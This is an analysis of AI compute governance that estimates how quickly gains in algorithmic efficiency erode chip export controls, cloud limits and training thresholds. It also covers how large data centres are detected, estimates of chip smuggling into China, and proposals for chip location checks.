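That is about a sixteenth of 10^26, so the company has to wait until efficiency has risen 16-fold. The wait is about 2.5 years if efficiency triples each year, but only about eight months if it rises 60-fold each year. Researchers have published estimates at both ends of that range.

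A company that rents its chips also benefits from cheaper hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run growth in computation per dollar at about 1.5 times a year. Combined with a g of 3, this divides the cost of reaching a given ability by 4.5 each year. Matching a run that costs $140 million today would cost about $1.5 million in three years.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

The most widely used estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. The compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Eight months corresponds to a g of 2.8, and the interval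 to a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The study covers only pre-training, so it leaves out developers' gains from refining models afterwards.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured abilities more directly by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how far extra compute alone moves a model up the scale, because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training method. They credited the rest of the improvement to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate of g is 6, but it depends heavily on which Llama models they use. Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50.

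The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers want governments to be able to halt AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) groups models by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, it tracks the smallest training run that had achieved it and measures the factor by which that minimum fell per year between 2023 and 2025. The median factor across scores is 16, and a weighted average is about 60. Results for individual scores range from 2 to about 30,000, and some are based on only two models.

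A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that the result came from two models with unusually wasteful training runs, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When the author removed both, the median stayed at 16× per year and the weighted average fell to 44×. The commenter accepted this and agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress, but still thought the method overstates progress because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. The author forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

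| Estimate | Evidence | g | Range | Wait for the company with 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | About 3 | 1.8–5.3 | 2.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark scores | About 6 | 1–50 | 1.6 years |
| MIRI, median | Smallest run to reach each score, 2023–2025 | 16 | 2 to about 30,000 across scores | 1.0 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | About 60 | The same | 0.7 years |

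Anson Ho, first author on both academic studies, reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research institute Epoch AI. He gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

The estimates differ partly because Ho and Besiroglu's team looked at how fast methods improved at predicting text, while MIRI looked at how quickly anyone could reproduce an ability that another developer had already demonstrated. If a control is meant to keep an ability away from smaller developers, the speed of reproduction matters more, and the team's estimate of 3 is probably too low. But MIRI's estimate of 60 depends so much on a few models that no government should plan around it.

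### Whether small developers get the whole gain

Part of the measured gain comes from distilling large models into small ones. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, that kept 97% of the larger model's ability for 3% of its training compute. Somebody has to train the large model first, so a control that prevented the first large run would also slow the followers, who would have nothing to copy. A control that only keeps followers from using large clusters would still leave them a large model to copy.

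Other gains may be available only to developers with a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most progress between 2017 and 2023 came from switching to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and from finding a better balance between parameters and training data. Both changes help more as training runs grow. In the paper's experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16.

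*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a breakdown in which efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, but changes that work equally well at any scale contributed only about 2.6-fold, or roughly 9% a year. At that rate, the company with 1,000 H100s would wait 32 years.

There are good reasons not to rely on that figure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* ran experiments only up to 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23. It did not test improvements in data or post-training. Runs of 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP are also large enough to benefit from most methods that need scale. Epoch AI adds that models improved in the year to February 2026 with little growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

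The finding still matters for long forecasts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that if new algorithms help only large runs, a developer with a fixed amount of compute eventually stops improving. That developer might then look for methods suited to small runs, as university laboratories already do. The formula C / g^t is therefore more reliable for a 16-fold gap than for a 10,000-fold one.

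### What a tenfold cut in compute does

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls as a power of training compute. The exponent was about 0.05:

loss ∝ C^−0.05

If a model's loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, cutting a developer's compute by 90% raises the loss by only about 12%, and cutting it by 99% raises the loss by about 26%. Later researchers revised this formula, partly by changing the balance between parameters and data, but it shows why cuts in compute can look ineffective.

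Loss is a poor measure of the capability a developer gives up by training with less compute. It averages over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict. A small improvement in the average can come from the rare tokens that determine whether a proof or program is correct, and skills such as GPT-3's arithmetic can appear over a narrow range of compute.

A 12% rise in loss can be a serious setback, judging by the capability scale that Ho and colleagues (2025) built. On their central figures, the same tenfold cut in compute lowers a model's score by about 0.39 points, more than a third of the 1.05-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also fitted a curve relating the score to the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. On that curve, a drop of 0.39 points makes the tasks about a quarter as long. Both conversions are rough.

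Delay is easier to interpret than either measure. If a developer's compute is cut by a factor r and then stays fixed, efficiency makes up the difference after:

delay = log(r) ÷ log(g)

For a tenfold cut, the delay is 2.1 years at g = 3, 1.3 years at g = 6, ten months at g = 16 and under seven months at g = 60. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) describes the same relationship from the developer's side. The scaling law's exponent determines how little each additional FLOP achieves, and the efficiency doubling rate determines how soon the developer can afford it.

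Under this formula, each tenfold cut in the chip limit adds the same delay, at most 2.1 years, but the returns diminish because each cut requires much more supervision. To hold developers to 10,000 chips, an authority has to watch the few that could assemble more. At 1,000 it has to watch many more companies, and at 100 it has to watch universities and small firms as well.

### Chip controls

In the earlier example of the country with a million chips, an export control reduces yearly additions from 500,000 to 100,000. The table expresses the missing capacity as a delay at g = 3.

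| Years of control | Capacity lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 3.4 months |
| 2 | 40% | 5.6 months |
| 3 | 48% | 7.1 months |
| 4 | 53% | 8.3 months |
| 5 | 57% | 9.3 months |

The first year of the control delays the country by more than three months, and the fifth year adds less than one month. Because 20% of the supply continues, the delay can never exceed about a year and a half. At g = 6, the delays are about 40% shorter. All these estimates are slightly too high, because the country keeps adding some chips while it catches up.

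If the government closed every remaining source of supply, the country would have lost 60% of its capacity after three years, and the delay would rise from seven months to ten. But the extra three months are the hardest to obtain, because the remaining 100,000 chips a year include smuggled and domestically made ones, which stricter licensing hardly affects.

These delays apply to a country's total capacity. A government that cares most about one training run can give it 100,000 of the 1.3 million chips the country still has after three years, so the shortage may not delay that run. Other users would then have fewer chips for experiments and for serving customers.

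A fixed limit on chip performance stays effective for longer if the aim is to keep American developers ahead of Chinese ones than if it is to keep a particular ability out of China's reach. American developers can buy each new generation of chips, while the limit holds Chinese buyers to the same speed per chip, so the gap between the best chips on each side widens unless Chinese manufacturers catch up. But the limit becomes less effective at blocking a particular ability every year, because software gets more out of the chips it allows.

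### Cloud limits

The American limit on remote access, 12 million TPP, counts processing speed, so it adjusts automatically for faster chips but not for better algorithms. A tenant at the limit has the equivalent of about 758 H100s, which perform 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year (g = 3), a 90-day run on those chips would match today's 10^25 FLOP runs 1.3 years from now and today's 10^26 FLOP runs 3.4 years from now. At g = 16, those times fall to about six months and 1.4 years.

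To hold the tenant's abilities constant, BIS would have to divide the limit by g every year. At g = 3, the limit would fall from the equivalent of 758 H100s to 253 after one year, 84 after two and 28 after three. Many small operators rent out 28 chips, which fit in four standard servers, and they would all have to investigate who owns their customers.

A stricter cloud limit would take effect quickly because providers can withdraw rented chips, but halving the limit would gain only about seven and a half months if efficiency triples each year (g = 3), and three months if it grows sixteenfold (g = 16). If BIS reviewed the limit only every two years, efficiency gains would cancel out a halving well before the next review.

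### Training licences

A fixed training threshold becomes outdated in two ways. The largest developers keep spending more, so more models exceed it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year and says they have probably now passed 10^26 FLOP. Models below the threshold also become more capable. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year (g = 3), then after two years a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP produces what took 10^26 when legislators set the threshold, and the developer needs no licence for it.

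*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that an authority has to lower its threshold as efficiency rises, because small clusters that nobody monitors eventually become sufficient to train a dangerous model. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably be infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough. As a rough indication of how far off that is, one H100 running for 180 days could reproduce one of today's 10^26 FLOP runs about nine years from now if efficiency triples each year (g = 3), or three and a half years from now at g = 16. Both figures assume a 16,000-fold gain in efficiency, which such small runs may never see if the best methods need scale.

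A training-run licence protects longest against abilities that are far beyond the reach of small developers when the law takes effect. It protects for much less time if the dangerous ability takes only slightly more computing power than the licensing threshold.

### Compute that training thresholds leave out

Developers can also improve a model's abilities after pre-training, for example through reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to use approaches that score well. The European Commission counts the compute used for this, but a rule limited to pre-training compute, such as the one Heim and Koessler proposed, would not.

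An official who ranked AI models by training compute would have examined GPT-4.5 before its more capable successor, GPT-5. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. GPT-5 still scores 0.56 points higher on the scale of Ho and colleagues (2025), which is about a year's progress at the frontier.

A model can do more without being changed if a user lets it reason for longer, or has it attempt a problem many times and keeps the best answer. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the training thresholds in the EU law and Biden's revoked order do not count this inference computation. As an illustration, he describes an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can use far more compute on each answer.

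The extra computation needed for one important problem can be small. A model with 200 billion parameters performs about 4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it produces. A thousand attempts of 100,000 tokens each take 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/250,000 of the computation in a 10^25 FLOP training run. One H100 would finish in under five days, even at 10% utilisation. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year, through competition and better hardware as well as better algorithms.

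Chip controls restrict inference and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, and the American cloud limit counts a tenant's capacity regardless of what the chips are used for. Training licences therefore weaken more than the other two controls as developers move compute from pre-training to later stages. Heavy inference may even help an authority because, as Barnett notes, a model that becomes dangerous only when it uses a great deal of compute may need the kind of large cluster that a government already monitors. Monitoring large clusters would not help with a problem that one chip can solve in five days.

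### How far followers lag

Measured gaps between leading models and their followers offer a check on these calculations. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch AI's capability index was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025.

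The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the leading open model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, the average lag of four months could be seven or eight. But people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting may make those models look worse than they are.

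How much less compute would produce such lags? Suppose leaders and followers both increase their compute fivefold a year and use equally efficient methods, with g at 3. The leaders' compute, adjusted for efficiency, then grows 15-fold a year. A follower with a tenth of a leader's compute would be this far behind:

log(10) ÷ log(15) ≈ 0.85 years

That lag is ten months, much shorter than the 2.1 years for a developer whose compute stays fixed. A lag of four months would correspond to about 2.5 times less compute, and one of seven months to about five times less. Followers that copy leading models could keep the same lag with even less compute. The measured gaps are therefore compatible with a shortage of chips, but they don't show that export controls caused it.

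The company with 1,000 H100s also doesn't have to wait 2.5 years to train a model if it can download a comparable open one after four months. None of the three controls restricts the download, so they can lengthen that four-month wait only by slowing the developers that publish the parameters.

### Whether limits on compute slow research

These calculations assume that controls do not affect g. If researchers need large clusters to invent better methods, restricting compute would also lower g, and every control would last longer.

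*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the FLOP and hardware used in the original experiments behind 36 pre-training innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

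The most striking case is the transformer, whose inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips. A single H100 could do that much computation in 28 hours. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic research in rival countries, which already have enough chips for it.

His method misses some of the compute that research needs. It counts published experiments but leaves out failed ones, later tests of whether a method works at full scale, and methods that companies keep secret. It also gives every innovation equal weight, although a few have mattered far more than the rest. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

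The transformer fits both accounts. Its inventors needed few chips, but others had to train much larger models to discover its value. Under a strict cap, researchers might still have invented it but failed to see its importance. Barnett finds that, among innovations that needed significant computation, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Caps at that level might slow research, but today's export controls leave China with far more than 1,000 chips.

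### Why the largest developers still arrive first

The main counterargument is that efficiency helps everyone. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of getting more from each dollar of compute. The "access effect" lets more people train a model of a given quality. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" lets each developer train a better model for the same money.

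If three developers have large, medium and small budgets, and none can yet produce a certain ability, rising efficiency will let the large developer produce it first, then the medium one, then the small one. By the time the small developer can produce it, the large one can produce something better. Pilz and colleagues add that large developers have also raised their budgets faster than others and keep many of their best methods to themselves, which widens the gap.

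Later evidence supports much of this. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods that all developers share gave a 7.5-fold gain. It also finds that some developers need up to 61 times more compute than others to reach the same ability, which suggests that the best methods spread slowly. But technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, where smaller developers work.

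Large developers can lose their lead if better performance stops being useful. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer gains little by spending more on the problem. A dangerous ability might have a similar ceiling. Once a model can guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen, a better model may add little to the danger, but each new developer that reaches the same level increases the number of people who could misuse the ability.

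The largest developers reach a dangerous ability first, which gives governments a warning period. Governments can require those few developers to test for the ability, then prepare before others catch up. The company with 1,000 H100s catches up after 2.5 years at g = 3 and after eight months at g = 60, or perhaps four months if somebody publishes a comparable model. Even in four months, software companies could use the leading model to find and repair flaws. Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may favour the attacker, because a very capable model may still not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one designed, in which case a longer warning period would help little.

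In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept that small amounts of unregistered compute would probably escape an international system of chip oversight. They think the system could still govern the most powerful models, which they expect to be the main source of risk, but this argument only supports controls aimed at those models.

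### Falling and relative thresholds

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that EU law lets the Commission update the 10^25 threshold but contains no formula for doing so. The paper also cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Barnett wants thresholds to fall instead. A rising threshold keeps the law focused on a few leading developers, whereas Barnett's approach keeps it focused on the same level of ability.

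A relative threshold rises automatically as training runs grow. A law might cover any run at least a tenth as large as the biggest known one. If the biggest run this year takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If the biggest run grows fivefold, next year's threshold is 2.5 × 10^26. If the compute needed to reproduce a model falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3), a developer could by then reproduce this year's leading model with 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP and fall outside the law. A relative threshold, like Hooker's annual percentile, suits a government that worries about unfamiliar abilities at the frontier, but after twelve months it would no longer cover a reproduction of last year's most dangerous model unless another rule did.

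Officials who set a falling threshold have to choose g in advance. Starting from 10^26, the threshold after two years should be 1.1 × 10^25 if g is 3 and 3.9 × 10^23 if g is 16, a 28-fold difference. If they set g too low, they miss dangerous models, and if they set it too high, they regulate hundreds of harmless ones. Instead of forecasting, they could lower the threshold each time a smaller model passed a test for a dangerous ability, setting it just below the compute used to train that model. The threshold would always be one model late, and it could fall too far if that model had been copied from a larger one.

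Using two thresholds would make a mistake less harmful. An authority could keep requiring licences above a high threshold and require only a short notification above a much lower one, then investigate the notified models that did well on cheap tests. Barnett argues that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict research into more efficient methods, perhaps by tracking leading researchers and interviewing them about their work. This would address the cause of the erosion, but it would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and it would fail if researchers moved to an uncooperative country or if AI systems took over the research.

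Even a carefully lowered threshold gets harder to enforce as it falls. At g = 3, a licence that started at 10^26 FLOP would have to cover runs of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. A company could complete a run of that size in about 108 days on 1,000 H100s, in a building that needed little more than a megawatt to power them.

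## Whether large computing capacity can be found and withheld

Sastry and colleagues rated computing power "high" on both detectability (whether it can be found) and excludability (whether it can be withheld). By December 2026 there was enough evidence to check both ratings. Researchers using public sources had located nearly half of the world's AI computing capacity. The largest AI data centre draws more than 1,000 megawatts and is almost impossible to miss in satellite images, although an analyst has little chance of picking out a one-megawatt building. On excludability, prosecutors and journalists had documented a large flow of restricted chips into China.

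### What outsiders can see of a large data centre

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centres whose computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts in total, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. The five largest were all in the United States. The last column gives the number of H100s that would match each site's peak speed.

| Site | Owner | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents |
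|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers find and measure such places. They start from news reports, company announcements and building permits, then search satellite images for three things that warehouses and factories rarely have together: large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can draw:

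power for computing = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. They expect four in five of their estimates of how much power the computers draw to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but misidentifying a cooling system can cause a larger error. When they did this at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

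Other records help catch such errors. Air-quality permits list backup generators, grid operators announce large new customers, and companies sometimes publish the number of chips. For the Abilene site, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that purchase records could also reveal unannounced sites, because a data centre needs many specialised components besides its chips.

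Researchers can estimate a data centre's computing capacity without the owner's cooperation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, for example, includes an estimate for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. But researchers often can't tell who is renting a site they have measured, or how much of it each tenant uses. They also can't tell what the chips are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that climate simulations and financial modelling can draw power much as AI training does, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the regular traffic between chips that would reveal a training run stays on the data centre's internal network.

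### How small a cluster can be before the signs fail

The table assumes 1.25 kilowatts per H100 before cooling, the rate at the Amazon cluster that Sastry and colleagues described, and 40% utilisation.

| Power | H100s | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 80,000 | 37 days | Usually all three signs |
| 10 MW | 8,000 | 1 year | Some signs, shared with hundreds of ordinary data centres |
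| 1 MW | 800 | 10 years | Little that is distinctive |
| 0.1 MW | 80 | 100 years | Practically nothing |

Epoch AI says its search can miss sites below 100 megawatts, but researchers can measure much smaller sites once they know where to look. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* estimates that one site, whose buildings and cooling units are visible from above, has 16 megawatts of power and about 20,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity.

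Smaller data centres are harder to pick out because there are more candidates to check. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. An international inspectorate could visit that many, but not the 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts unless it had some other reason to suspect a particular site. Small clusters also have no power signature that an outsider would recognise. The signs of a cluster therefore become unreliable below about 100 megawatts and are of little use at 1 megawatt.

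The American limit on remote access, equivalent to about 758 H100s, is at the bottom of this range. BIS cannot realistically enforce it with satellites and has to rely on records from chip suppliers and data centres. A government hiding its own project is even harder to catch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that a well-hidden site with strong security would be hard to detect through inspections, supplier records and aerial images.

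### How much capacity is in large sites

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. When the project began in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

Some of the missing 54% is in large buildings, because the researchers mostly leave out sites that opened before 2024 and their coverage is thinner outside the United States. Barnett says the "vast majority" of AI chips, weighted by performance, are concentrated in relatively few large data centres. The true share in large data centres is probably well over half, but nobody has measured it directly.

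The largest sites are also getting easier to see, since the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But even a small hidden share of the world's chips could support a large training run. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 1% of that was in places no authority knew about, the hidden chips were the equivalent of 220,000 H100s, which together could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 13 days.

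### How many chips smugglers have moved to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of the AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The researchers estimated the same quantity in two ways. First they added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have arrived, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of diverted chips, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but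 allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged chips really did reach China. The total is then:

150,000 ÷ detection rate

The first method gives an estimate of 600,000 chips if investigators detect 25% of the traffic, 1.5 million if they detect 10%, and fewer than 190,000 if they detect 80%. Most of the uncertainty in this method comes from the assumed detection rate.

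The second method starts with the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. It multiplies the number of traders, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, and adds an allowance for buyers who do not use a trader. The central estimate is 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the first method. Averaging the two estimates produces a narrower range than either method alone. The narrower range is justified only if the two methods' errors are largely independent.

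Earlier estimates are lower but overlap. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. These estimates support each other less than they appear to, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS estimate.

Customs data offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the largest American prosecution, the gap would pay for about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as how they record goods in transit.

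### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed case

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, over the alleged diversion of servers worth $2.5 billion. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a second case that month, involving servers worth $170 million. The government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*.

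Prosecutors have specified quantities much smaller than the headline figures. Epoch AI notes that the Super Micro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, though it suggests that at least half of the $2.5 billion went there. A plea deal in another case covers 1,776 H100s.

Super Micro and Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, account for nearly 90% of the alleged total in Epoch AI's database. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Some of the other 50,000 are suspected of having gone to China. Nobody has proved this in court. The US government has confirmed a criminal investigation but has not announced charges against the company.

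Megaspeed denies any violation, and an internal Nvidia inquiry found no evidence of diversion, according to ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China*. Monitorul de Galati's *Megaspeed, investigată de autoritățile americane pentru posibilul transfer ilegal de cipuri Nvidia* reports that Singapore's authorities did not find sufficient evidence. Singapore has charged an alleged associate of Megaspeed's former head with making false statements to Super Micro, but the charges do not name Megaspeed.

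American officials began investigating in 2024 and visited the company in June 2025, the month Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. The Tom's Hardware article *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a *New York Times* report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. Whatever happened to the chips, the case suggests that access to them is hard to restrict after sale. Nvidia had counted the company's processors and officials had inspected the premises, yet more than a year later there was no public account of where the remaining 50,000 were.

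### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access to computing capacity rented from abroad could supply a quarter of China's total AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

The United States tolerated most of these rentals until the November 2026 rule. If the rule works, the estimate for 2027 will be too high.

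### What a location check would show

The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills in the December defence package, is meant to make smuggling easier to detect. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March by 42 votes to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, but it had not become law when Eastland described it on 4 December.

The March version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as possible mechanisms, so the bill would not necessarily require electronic trackers, despite its reputation. The department would choose among the mechanisms and could waive some requirements if they threatened American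 competitiveness.

A location signal works by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be no further away than:

distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres, so it can't be in southern China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away. A reply after 25 milliseconds means the chip could be up to 2,500 kilometres away, so it could be in China or on a slow connection in Malaysia. The method is better at confirming that a chip is in the right region than at finding one that has left it. If a chip stops replying, officials learn that they need to investigate, but not where the chip went.

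The industry disagrees about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it. On 30 November Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a processor's location for government audits. The claim of infeasibility is therefore hard to defend, at least for customers willing to run the software.

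Physical inspections need less new technology. If 5% of a site's chips are missing, an inspector who checks the serial numbers of 59 chips chosen at random from the site's records has a 95% chance of finding a gap:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95

Seven checks would be enough at a site missing 37% of its chips, the share implied by the unproven Megaspeed figures. But the March text calls for "periodic" audits, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as they are for nuclear sites. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but "periodic" does leave the timing open.

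Even a perfect location check would not reveal who was using a chip remotely or whether it was training a model. For example, a chip in Johor would pass the check while serving a customer in Beijing. Measuring the computation would require a meter on the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the H100 already has counters that could be adapted, but their designers meant them for debugging and did not protect them against tampering. It cites an estimate that purpose-built mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

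### Malaysia's disclosure plan

On 12 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a planned law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*. Fifty-five of the country's 117 approved data-centre projects were operating by then. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* adds that the requirement will cover only chips under American export controls, and that the government expects to introduce the bill in 2027.

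Electricity figures alone would be a weak check on the number of chips. Epoch AI finds that data centres typically draw 60–80% of their maximum power on average. A site that draws an average of 10 megawatts, ignoring cooling, could therefore hold from 10,000 to about 13,300 H100s. That difference of about 3,300 chips is more than four times the American limit on remote access. Serial numbers would be much more useful, but the minister did not say whether operators would have to supply them or whether officials would inspect the sites.

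The ministry also doesn't yet have details about the operators' Chinese customers. Some operators may not have them either, because a company that rents out floor space and electricity often doesn't know who uses its tenants' servers.

### Training one model at several distant sites

Rules that count chips by location assume that developers train a model in one place, where the chips can exchange results quickly. Distance slows this exchange, but developers can reduce the delay by building very fast links between sites or by letting each site work alone for longer between exchanges.

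Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Those are among the largest multi-site runs that developers have acknowledged, but neither company published how much efficiency it lost. Better figures exist for a much smaller run in 2024, when the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. The run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the EU's threshold. The chips spent 83% of the time computing when the work was spread around the world, and 96% when it stayed within the United States.

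At 83%, a run takes about a fifth longer than it would with no waiting, so 7,000 H100s would need about 50 days instead of 42 to reach 10^25 FLOP. A frontier run might lose far more time because a larger model has more data to exchange, but a delay of roughly a fifth would not deter a developer with a strong reason to divide the work.

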